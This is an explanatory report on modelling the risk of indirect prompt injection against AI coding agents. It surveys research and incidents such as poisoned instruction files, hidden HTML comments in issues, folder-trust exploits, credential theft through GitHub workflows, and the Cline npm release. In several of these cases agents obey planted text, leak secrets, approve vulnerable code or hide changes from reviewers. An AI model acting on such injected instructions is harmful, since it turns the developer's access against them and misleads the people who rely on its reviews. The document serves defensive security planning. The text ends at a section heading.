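# How businesses can model the risk of text-borne attacks on AI coding agents, and why many have not

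## Coding agents, injected instructions and threat models

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and change code to carry out a software task. Well-known examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date coding agents to about 2024. Earlier tools completed code as a programmer typed, and later chat assistants wrote code on request. A person decided what to do with the text those tools produced, whereas an agent can act on text directly, including text from outside the business such as bug reports, documentation and web pages. An attacker can write instructions into any of these, a technique called indirect prompt injection. An attack that reaches a business this way is a text-borne attack.

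### One task through the loop

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, traces an example in its documentation in which a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a program's login code. The task takes four turns.

A coding agent's harness is the software that loads text into the model, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the context in OpenAI's product: general instructions for the model, tool definitions, a note on permissions, any instructions supplied by the user or project, and a description of the working directory. The developer's one-sentence request comes last. Each message carries a role label, which can be, from highest to lowest priority, system, developer, user or assistant.

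The model uses this to produce either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to act. In the first turn it outputs a call to run the test suite. The harness runs the tests, adds the output (three failures) to the end of the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. In the second turn the model outputs calls to read the login code and its tests, and the harness appends the contents of both files. In the third it outputs calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, which now all pass. The fourth turn contains only a message that the bug is fixed, with no tool call, so the loop stops.

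Text that enters the context tends to stay there. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the test output from the first turn is still present when the model edits code in the third. The harness replaces older material with a summary only when a session grows very long. The harness also works with the developer's own access. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could. A larger task can chain dozens of tool calls, and a developer is unlikely to read more than a fraction of the output.

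### Why instructions and data mix

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a similar task in which an outsider has planted a file that the tests use. When the tests run, the file prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the source code needs the new one. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can forge logins once the code uses it. The notice reaches the model by the same route as a genuine test failure.

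*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and in the 1990s attackers learned to type SQL into web forms so that the database would execute it. Parameterised queries fixed this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because the request, the source file and the test output form one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it.

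Developers use role labels to try to restore the separation. They train models to follow text with a user label and to treat text with a tool label as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep to the labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. If the label had determined how the models represented the text, the classifier would have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, it put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent across four models.

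Inside the model, a command that sounds like a user's looks much like a real user command. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a secret file to an outsider, Ye and colleagues recorded a success rate of 2 per cent where the injected command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 per cent where it registered most strongly. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the result may not fully apply to larger ones. Models also refuse many injections. Ye and colleagues attribute the refusals to memory of known attack patterns, which would explain why unfamiliar wording gets through. This explanation is more of an inference, because the classifier results are good evidence that the label is weak but weaker evidence of what a model relies on when it refuses.

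Sources disagree about whether the weakness is permanent. David C thinks it probably is, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that can be steered into using them for someone who lacks them. Ye and colleagues attribute the weakness to how current models represent roles, which may be fixable. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person does, but adds that using such a model will not always be feasible or worth the cost. OpenAI had earlier written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Anthropic states in *How we contain Claude across products* that the model alone cannot provide complete protection. A business can choose its controls now without settling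 whether the weakness is permanent, since neither company promises that every injection will fail.

### The user as victim

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read during its normal work, so that the model follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They noted that earlier researchers had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They showed that a third party could attack other people's systems remotely by planting text where a model was likely to retrieve it, and their examples included imported code.

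Willison (2024), a programmer who writes often on the subject, complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its own restrictions. A company that confuses the two will ask whether its own developers would try to jailbreak the model, decide that they would not, and move on.

Pelaseyed (2026) writes in *The Threat Model for Coding Agents is Backwards* that with coding agents "the user is the victim, not the attacker". Pelaseyed's company works on agent security and has an interest in the point, but the reasoning is sound. A developer gains no new access by tricking the agent, because they already have legitimate access to everything it can reach, while an outsider could gain all of that access. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), the attacker can only write or rename files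 in a repository, and the victim is the developer who later opens that repository with an agent.

The gap in authority between attacker and agent can be even wider when the agent runs in a CI/CD pipeline, the automated jobs that test, build and release code when something changes in a repository. *GitInject* (2026) assumes an attacker who can propose a change or file an issue but cannot change the main branch or read the project's secrets. The agent that processes the attacker's text holds a token, a credential with stated permissions, that allows it to write to the repository.

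OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service employee, who acts for an employer but deals all day with strangers, some of whom lie. Sensible employers do not rely on the employee to catch every lie, so they also cap the refunds one employee can give. The comparison is useful but limited, because an employee can normally tell whether the boss or a customer is speaking, while the findings on role labels suggest that a model may not distinguish between sources in this way.

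The same planning should cover one kind of case that falls outside the definition. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the colleague ran it. One of its steps sent cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. This was direct injection because the instructions came through the user, although the user was also a victim.

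### Threat models and risk models

A threat model is a structured account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, how they could reach it, and what stops them. Practitioners commonly build one by answering four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and was that enough? Adam Shostack introduced these questions in *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, later used them as its basis.

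For the login task, a team answers the first question by drawing a diagram of the developer's machine, the agent, the repository, the test suite and every service the agent can reach. The diagram should mark each trust boundary, a point where data passes from a party with less authority to a process with more. The second question is what an attacker could send across those boundaries, and the planted test file is one answer. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes this step as a shift of attention from how a product should work to how someone might abuse it. The third question is how to respond to each threat, for example by denying the agent that runs the tests any power to edit source code. For the fourth, the team checks the result, and it has to do so again whenever the system changes. The Manifesto values continuous refinement over a single delivery,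 and a model that a team drew up before it adopted agents is out of date.

A threat model can list forty dangers without indicating which to deal with first. A risk model adds estimates of likelihood and loss. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* gives the business reason: security losses are business losses, and the aim is to make good investment decisions. For text-borne attacks the simplest version is a product of three numbers:

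expected yearly loss = attempts per year × attack success rate × loss per successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted. Suppose a business faces 40 attempts a year, with a success rate of 2 per cent and a loss of $50,000 per success. Its expected loss is $40,000 a year. The business then moves to a better model, which cuts the success rate to 0.5 per cent. Encouraged by this, it gives the agent access to live customer systems, which raises the loss per success to $500,000. The expected loss is now $100,000 a year, even though each attempt is only a quarter as likely to succeed.

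Anthropic reports a similar trend in its own use of agents. Safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while each new capability and permission increases the damage a failure could do. Expected loss is an average, so it can hide a rare loss large enough to ruin the company. A business therefore needs to consider the worst case as well as the expected one. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

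### What the conventional model assumed

In the conventional threat model for software development, code could be hostile, including dependencies (packages that a business uses but other people write). Careful teams therefore fixed the versions they used, verified signatures and reviewed source code. The model also covered human error. A developer might give away a password in response to a convincing email, so companies trained staff and limited what one account could do.

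Documentation got different treatment. A README, a bug report or a page of advice could be wrong, or even malicious, but it could cause harm only if a developer read it, believed it and acted on it. The developer's judgement was the safeguard, and this was so obvious that there was little reason to write it down.

Coding agents break the assumption that documentation can do harm only if a person acts on it. The model may read a paragraph in one turn and request a command because of it in the next, and the harness may run that command with the developer's access before anyone has looked at the paragraph. This moves the trust boundary for written material from the developer's decision to act to the point where text enters the context. Some harnesses run commands only after the developer approves them, but the developer may then judge a command without having seen the text that led to it.

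Existing security reviews can miss injected instructions entirely. Anthropic argues that any outside resource a business gives an agent brings the risk of both hostile code and injected instructions. Traditional dependency audits address only the hostile code. Anthropic's example is a GitHub connector that passes its malware checks and then loads a poisoned README into the model's context.

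## What a coding agent reads and who can write it

A README that arrives through a connector is one of many sources of text a coding agent may read. A business has to know what its agents read before it can decide which text to distrust, and vendors document this only in part. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) listed these sources for twelve harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They had a model read each harness's source code and propose places from which text could enter the context. They then planted a random string in each place, ran the harness, and intercepted its request to the model to check whether the string arrived and under which role label.

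They confirmed 282 sources, ranging per agent from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in the open-source agent OpenClaw. Only 68 were memory or instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads as guidance from the project's owners. Configuration files accounted for 97 and add-on components for 79. The other 38 were details that the harness collects about its surroundings, such as file names and recent commits. A team that lists only its memory and instruction files therefore covers about a quarter of the sources. The true total is probably higher, because a manual search of Codex and Gemini CLI found 72 candidate sources, and the automated method had found only 66 of them.

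### An inventory of inputs

For each input, a threat model needs to record who can write it, whether a person sees the same text as the agent, when it loads, and what authority the harness gives it. Authority here mostly means the role label, with system text ranked highest and tool output lowest.

An MCP server is an add-on that uses the Model Context Protocol to give an agent data or tools from another service. A skill is an add-on consisting of a short instruction file for one kind of task. Developers can write skills themselves or install them from elsewhere, often as part of a plugin.

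The table combines the measurements by Li and colleagues with the vendors' own documentation. Harnesses differ, and a new version can change any cell.

| Input | Who can write it | Does a person see the same text? | When it loads | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Maintainers; anyone whose branch the agent checks out | Yes, if they find every copy | At launch; in some harnesses also when the agent opens a subfolder | User role in Codex and Claude Code; system role in Cline and Kimi CLI |
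| Source comments | Contributors; authors of any copied code | Yes, in the file | When the agent opens the file | Tool output |
| READMEs and project documentation | Maintainers and contributors | Not always: the displayed page leaves out comments | When the agent opens the file, or at launch if an instruction file imports it | Tool output, or the authority of the importing file |
| Issues, pull request descriptions and comments | On a public repository, anyone with an account | Not always, for the same reason | When the agent fetches them or a workflow passes them on | Tool output if the agent fetches them; user text if a workflow pastes them into the prompt |
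| Commit messages | Anyone whose commits the agent checks out | GitHub shortens long ones | At launch in Claude Code (the latest five) | System role in Claude Code |
| File and folder names | Anyone who supplies files | Rarely, in deep folders | At launch in Gemini CLI | User role in Gemini CLI |
| Dependency documentation | The package's authors | Few developers open it | When the agent opens the package | Tool output, but user role for a CLAUDE.md inside the package |
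| Build, test and error logs | Authors of any code or test that runs | Yes, but few people read a whole log | After each run | Tool output, or user text if a workflow pastes them in |
| Web pages | Anyone | Not always: styling can hide text | When the agent searches or fetches | Tool output |
| MCP servers | The publisher writes the tool descriptions; users of the connected service write much of the output | Rarely | Descriptions on connection; output on each call | Tool definitions and tool output |
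| Skills and plugins | Their publisher | Yes, if they open the files | Name and description at launch; full text on use | System role in most harnesses for the name and description; user role in Claude Code |
| The agent's own memory notes | The agent | Only if someone opens the file | Every session | User role in Claude Code |

Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they can write. Attackers at the lowest level can post issues, pull requests and code comments, and publish web pages. Those at the next level can also publish MCP servers and skills. The lowest level is enough for most rows of the table.

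Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that it also matters whose agent reads the text. A project's maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, so a malicious README harms visitors. A malicious issue harms the maintainers instead, because anyone can write one and the maintainers' agents read it. A business that uses open-source packages and also runs a public repository is exposed to both risks. Closing the repository to outsiders protects against malicious issues, but not against malicious text in packages and web pages.

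Logs are easy to leave off the list because they seem to come from the business's own machines. In *GitInject*, Isbarov and colleagues examined a workflow that passes raw logs to Claude with instructions to repair a failing build and carry out any deployment steps the logs mention. The researchers added a test whose failure message contained false deployment steps, and in all five runs Claude moved a release tag to code that nobody had reviewed. The attack worked only from the repository owner's account. When they repeated it from an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub did not fill in a field that the workflow checks, so the job never started. An inventory should therefore record who can trigger the agent as well as who can write the text it reads.

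The entry for an MCP server can also go out of date. Maloyan and Namiot list an attack in which a server changes its behaviour after the user has approved it.

A person and an agent can read different versions of the same document, and the same words can have different authority depending on how the agent loads them. These two further findings change a threat model more than the length of the list does.

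### Text that people do not see

GitHub stores issues, pull requests and READMEs as Markdown, a plain-text format, and shows readers a formatted page that leaves out some of the stored text. Most agents receive the stored version, including the text missing from the page. Nakibly and Babo found an issue, filed against Gemini CLI in July 2026, that looked like an ordinary bug report to the maintainers but also contained hidden instructions for the project's own triage agent.

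Nakibly and Babo looked for four ways of hiding text:

- HTML comments, which GitHub never displays
- invisible Unicode characters, which can spell out a whole message without a visible mark
- mathematical notation in the same colour as the page
- styling instructions that hide part of a page

GitHub removes hidden styling, but package registries, documentation sites and editor previews may apply it, so the same README can look different from site to site. Published demonstrations often use invisible Unicode, but in real repositories nearly all hidden text aimed at agents is in HTML comments, which need no special characters and don't stand out because projects already use them everywhere.

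This everyday use makes hidden text hard to judge. Many projects put guidance for contributors in HTML comments in their issue templates, and GitHub copies the template into every new issue, so a hidden comment in a stranger's issue may have come from the project itself. Some teams also hide text from colleagues on purpose. One pull request to pandas-stubs, a Python project, contained a plan for the AI agent with a note that human reviewers could not see it. The plan was harmless, but a reviewer who approved the pull request from the displayed page would have missed text that the agent had read.

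Other projects coordinate their agents through hidden markers. One agent posts a hidden claim on an issue so the others leave that issue alone. Some markers record that a change has passed review. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, and whether a forgery would work depends on whether the program that reads it checks who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo did not audit those programs, and they found no attack that copied a marker a project actually uses.

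A person can also miss text that isn't technically hidden. GitHub cuts off long commit titles, and Li and colleagues put instructions in the part that shows only when a reader expands the title. Gemini CLI searches down through up to 200 folders for its instruction files. In another demonstration by Li and colleagues, a cautious developer checks the main instruction file and the obvious folders, but the harness loads a malicious instruction file from deep inside a build cache.

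Requiring a maintainer to read each issue before assigning an agent to it is therefore a weak safeguard, because the maintainer sees only the text that GitHub displays.

### Authority depends on the loading route

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads AGENTS.md instruction files before doing any work. It starts at the project's top folder and works down to the folder where the developer launched it, taking at most one file from each folder along the way. Instructions from folders closer to the launch folder come later in the prompt and override earlier ones. If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex uses that and ignores the AGENTS.md beside it.

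At launch, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the working folder and every folder above it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. It loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when it reads a file in that subfolder. Anthropic describes the contents as context rather than enforced configuration, so a sentence in CLAUDE.md can change what the model tries to do but cannot switch off a permission check.

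How an agent loads a document can affect how much authority the text has. If Claude opens a README during a task, the text arrives as tool output. But a CLAUDE.md file can import the README, as one of Anthropic's own examples does, and the README then loads at launch with the project's instructions. A maintainer might approve a contributor's edit to that README as a small documentation fix, and the edit would become part of the guidance for every later session.

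Isbarov and colleagues measured how much the route matters. Their framework creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attack, lets GitHub run the job, and examines the result. They used live workflows because an attack's success often depends on details that simulations leave out, such as where a job stores its credentials. AgentDojo, a simulated test of agent security, missed 10 of 14 attacks that succeeded live. The main experiments covered workflows for agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline) and 11 attack scenarios, with five runs of each.

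To compare routes, the researchers put each of two payloads either in the pull request's description or in an instruction file on the same branch. One payload told the reviewing agent to reveal a credential. The other told it not to mention unsafe comparisons of secret tokens, a security flaw that the pull request's code introduced. Nobody had accepted the branch into the project, but the workflow copied the branch's files into the workspace before the agent started, and the harness loaded the attacker's file as the project's own guidance.

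Seven of the nine models followed both payloads when they came from an instruction file, which gives fourteen cases to compare. In ten of them, the same payload failed when it came from the pull request description. It worked by either route in the other four, which were both payloads on GPT-4o mini and the approval payload on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted both payloads by both routes. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest tested from Google, followed both payloads from an instruction file. A different attack, a pull request description designed only to run up the owner's bill, still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7.

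On GitHub, every attack either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. To check whether this depended on exact wording, Isbarov and colleagues had a model rephrase each payload ten times and tested the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked when placed in the instruction file, and none worked in the description. The samples are small, so five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 per cent. Newer models have replaced all nine models tested, and the providers may have changed their harnesses after the researchers reported the problems.

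The researchers repeated the two Claude Code attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each service when placed in an instruction file. When placed in the pull request description, both failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, attacks in the description stole the credential in all five runs and got the flawed code past review in one. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate descriptions from project guidance, but they did not inspect the agent to confirm this. A business therefore cannot assume that an attack that fails on one platform will fail on another.

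For Claude, the difference between routes probably comes from how the harness presents CLAUDE.md, since Anthropic's GitHub workflow instructs the model to always read and follow that file. The role label alone does not explain the difference, because Anthropic says that CLAUDE.md reaches the model as a user message, and a description that a workflow pastes into the prompt is also user text. A model that complies with the file is following the harness's instructions, and it has no way to detect that an outsider wrote the file.

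Instruction files do not control everything an agent does. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) used malicious instruction files to try to make Claude Code and OpenCode write vulnerable code in 36 tasks. The share of secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. This is compatible with *GitInject*'s results, where a reviewer only had to stay silent about one flaw. Developers would not always have noticed the attempt. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode rarely mentioned it outside its reasoning, which a developer may never read.

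Li and colleagues tested a Codex reviewer that could approve and merge changes. Their pull request contained a new package with a serious vulnerability and an AGENTS.override.md file with an instruction to skip that package. Codex approved the change. Without the override file, it reported the vulnerability and asked for corrections. The attack left the maintainers' AGENTS.md unchanged, so checking that file for tampering would not have detected it.

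Injected text can also move from a weak route to a strong one if the agent copies it. A web page has little authority and disappears from the context when the session ends. But if the page leads the agent to write a sentence into an instruction file or a memory note, the harness loads that sentence in later sessions with more authority. Li and colleagues tested 1,761 pairs of sources in which text could gain authority, last longer, or both. They used harmless instructions, such as adding a greeting to a reply. With GPT-5.5, the text reached the stronger source in 1,315 cases, and in 1,034 the agent followed it in a later session on an unrelated task. The inventory should therefore list any file that the agent can edit and the harness later loads as something an outsider might write.

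### What trusting a folder grants

Several coding agents ask whether the developer trusts a folder before they start work in it. Saying yes can start programs, though a developer might think the question is only about the text the agent will read. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrates this with two attacks.

The attack on Codex uses the project's configuration file, which can define an MCP server that runs on the developer's machine. The definition names a program, which Codex starts as soon as the developer trusts the folder, even if nobody uses the server.

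The attack on Claude Code used project settings that control where the computer looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git, the standard version-control tool, as it starts up. With the altered settings, it ran a program of the same name from the repository. That program then passed the request to the real Git, so everything appeared normal. Both attacks ran before the developer typed a prompt, and neither needed a response from the model or the developer's approval of a command.

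The threat model should list this as hostile code that arrives as settings. It is not strictly prompt injection, because no model has to read anything. Neither a model that resisted every injection nor a rule that developers must approve each command would protect against it. Criminals already use this approach. Datadog cites fake recruiters who persuaded developers to open and trust malicious projects.

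Codex has a second check for hooks, which are settings that make the harness run a command automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session. The developer must review the exact definition of each project hook, and review it again if it changes. The review does not cover the contents of any script that the hook runs, and it does not apply to the MCP attack, which uses no hook.

Developers cannot always tell from the prompt what accepting it will do. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start a project's MCP servers once the developer accepts the prompt. Claude Code used to warn about these servers and offer to leave them off, but version 2.1 removed the warning. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* adds that Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, Cursor CLI mentions them in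 general terms, and Copilot CLI does not mention them. Trust is the default answer in all four. Datadog and Adversa AI both sell security products for AI agents, but a business can check these claims by opening a test project.

Trusting a folder therefore lets the project's settings run programs with the developer's access. Datadog advises treating the decision like running the project's setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials. Reading the files first is a poor substitute, because missing a single hiding place can let an attack through.

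A folder that was safe when the developer trusted it can also become unsafe. Li and colleagues found that when the twelve harnesses ran in a mode that skips approvals, only Claude Code and Aider still asked before editing their own configuration files. In the other ten, injected text could lead the agent to change a setting, which the harness would apply the next time it started.

In an automated pipeline, no one is present to answer a trust prompt. Help Net Security notes that Claude Code shows no trust dialog when it runs through Anthropic's official GitHub workflow. Whoever sets up the workflow makes the trust decision in advance for every branch it checks out.

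## How injected text leads to harm

Injected text causes harm only if the model outputs a tool call that serves the attacker, the harness executes it, and the file system or online service that receives the request accepts it. The model may ignore the injection, or a developer may refuse to approve the call, but the service rarely rejects the request. When an agent asks GitHub to post a comment, GitHub checks that the agent's token allows comments. It has no way to check whether the instruction came from the project's owner or from a stranger's bug report.

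### The confused deputy

Suppose a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, has permission to write to a system folder that also holds billing records. A user without access to that folder asks the compiler to save its output there, under the name of the billing file. The operating system allows the write because the compiler has permission, and the output replaces the billing records. The user didn't need to break a password or exploit a bug in the operating system. David C compares a language model to this kind of program, which is called a confused deputy.

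A coding agent is a more useful deputy to an attacker than the compiler, whose user could choose only a file name. An outsider who gets text into an agent's context can propose a whole task, and the agent will work out the steps and recover from errors. The flaw is also harder to fix in an agent. Engineers can make the compiler use the requesting user's permissions whenever it opens a file that the user named. They can't do the same in an agent's harness, because the harness can't identify which of the many texts in the context led to a given tool call.

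An agent's authority depends on where it runs. On a developer's laptop, it can normally do whatever the developer can. In a CI/CD pipeline, its authority comes from the workflow and, according to *GitInject*, usually includes a token for the repository and the ability to post public comments and run shell commands on the machine that runs the job. Some workflows can also start other workflows.

### The lethal trifecta

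In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through a model the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Willison's example is an attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner on users of GitHub's official MCP server. An attacker files an issue in a public repository, asking for a write-up of the owner's other projects. An agent that acts on the request reads the owner's private repositories and puts what it finds in a public pull request.

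The server worked as its makers intended. Developers want to read issues, read repositories and open pull requests, and a connector that offers all three supplies the whole trifecta. Separate connectors can also supply it in combination, even though each looks harmless when reviewed alone.

An agent can leak data to an attacker by writing it anywhere the attacker can read, including in a public comment. The agent does not need to connect to the attacker's computer.

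Theft requires the trifecta, but other kinds of harm do not. *GitInject* calls the trifecta the precondition for prompt injection attacks in general, yet its own experiments include exceptions. The pull request description that ran up the owner's bill needed no private data and sent nothing out. A business that used the trifecta as its only test would approve an agent that can rewrite the company's product, as long as the agent had no secrets and no outside connection.

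The table sorts harms by outcome. All five require text that an outsider can influence.

| Outcome | Private data needed? | Way to send data out needed? | What else the attacker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Yes | Yes | A tool that can read the agent's files or settings |
| Disclosed private code | Yes | Yes | Read access to a private repository |
| Altered code or releases | No | No | Permission to edit, merge or publish |
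| Forged approvals | No | No | A person or rule that acts on the agent's verdict |
| Wasted computing spend | No | No | A budget without a low cap |

Injected text can make an agent alter code, as NVIDIA's security testers demonstrated in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. In their demonstration, a compromised library checks whether it is running inside Codex and, if so, writes an AGENTS.md file. The file contains instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay, which stands in for a backdoor, to the program's main function and to leave the change out of the pull request summary.

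An attacker in this position can already run code through the library, but the agent also puts the change in the developer's own pull request. Once a colleague merges it, removing the library will not remove the delay. A real backdoor would also give the attacker a way in later, when the finished program runs on a customer's system, even with no outbound channel on the agent's machine.

A forged approval does harm only if a person or system acts on it. The Codex reviewer that Li and colleagues misled could merge changes, so its approval was enough to add a vulnerable package to the project. If a person makes the final decision, the same approval is bad advice, which they may or may not catch. *GitInject* focuses on the more exposed setup, in which an outside contribution starts the agent before any maintainer has approved the contribution.

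Wasted spending is the easiest of the five harms to limit. The attacker's text leads the agent into long, pointless work, and the owner pays for the model and the machine it runs on. The owner can set the maximum loss in advance with a spending cap, but no cap can do this for a stolen credential.

Running the attacker's program on the agent's machine is a route to the outcomes in the table, so the table does not list it separately. Several published cases stop at that point, and the eventual loss would have depended on what the machine could access.

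### Attacks through GitHub workflows

In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, disclosed an attack called Comment and Control, developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack worked against three agents that run in GitHub workflows: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. An outsider put the injected text in an issue or pull request.

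ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control*, a copy of Guan's post, explains the weakness in Anthropic's tool. The workflow pasted the pull request's title straight into the prompt and started Claude with no limit on which tools it could use. Claude also inherited the job's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include credentials. The attack stole credentials, including those that maintainers had stored to make the agent work. The agent wrote them into a comment or commit, so the attacker needed no server to receive them. A company watching for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have found only ordinary traffic to GitHub.

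Comment and Control was a demonstration, and all three vendors paid Guan's team a reward. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported that none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. Guan told Lyons that some users remained on vulnerable versions. Teams that rely on CVE alerts to learn what to update would not have been alerted to these flaws.

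Noma Security's GitLost, published in July 2026, used the same kind of text to carry the attacker's instructions, and obtained private code. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new feature that adds an AI agent to GitHub's automated jobs. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma attacked, which started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An issue that Noma opened in a public repository led the agent to copy private content into its public reply.

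Accounts of GitLost disagree about who should fix it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more of the responsibility on the configuration, since GitHub's guidance already recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible. Noma also got the agent past a guardrail meant to prevent such leaks. Both accounts can be right, because GitHub has no patch that would make the model reliably ignore a polite request in an issue, but whoever set up the workflow could have withheld the private repositories. GitHub also recommends having a separate job perform an agent's write operations, which helps against many attacks but less against this one, because the owner wanted the agent's comments posted. GitLost was also a demonstration,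 and Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing.

#### The Cline release

The unauthorised February 2026 release of the coding agent Cline did reach users. Cline's makers distribute its command-line version through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives an unusually full account.

On 21 December 2025 the company added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Claude had shell access, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. An attacker could therefore write an issue title with instructions that led Claude to run the attacker's code. The workflow's GitHub permissions looked modest because it could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code.

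But the workflow shared a cache with the job that published nightly releases. A cache stores files from one run so that later runs can reuse them. An attacker with code running in the issue workflow could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then add altered ones under the names the release job expected. When the release job next ran, it would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. A review of the agent's token would not have found this path, because the attack did not use the token.

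Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January. Cline did not act until Khan published the finding on 9 February, and then removed the workflows within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. A management page showed no active tokens, so staff believed they had finished. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed the open-source agent OpenClaw on users' machines without asking them. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

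The release was an actual intrusion, but prompt injection's role in it is inferred. Cline describes the injection as something an attacker could do, and does not say how the person who published the release obtained the token. But Cline credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which makes the route through the cache likely. The harm was mild because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package matched the previous version. That was luck, since the publisher could have used the same token to release something far worse.

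Cline removed the issue-sorting workflows and no longer uses caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now comes with a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced it. The company concluded that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted input is equivalent to giving that access to every GitHub user.

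### Attacks on developers' machines

An agent on a laptop usually has no list of permissions like a workflow's. It can use whatever the developer is logged in to.

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated such an attack in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. The injected text was ordinary setup notes and an error message. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. Claude installs the project's packages and tries to start it, but the program stops with an error that names a setup command. Claude runs the command, as the notes recommend. The setup script then looks up an attacker-controlled record in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and runs the text it finds there. This gives the attacker a remote shell, a live command line through which they can use the developer's account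 and read any credentials in its environment.

Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository contained no malicious code and that every file would pass review. The final instructions were indeed kept in an outside record, which the attacker could change at any time without touching the repository. But the second claim is too strong, because the setup script visibly ran whatever that record contained, and a reviewer who read the script closely should object to that. A person who followed the same notes by hand would have suffered the same attack. The agent removed the pause in which a person might have opened the script, and the developer's screen showed only two routine messages. Hall and Engelbrecht include no response from Anthropic. They recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including any script it starts and anything that script downloads.

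#### Forged error reports

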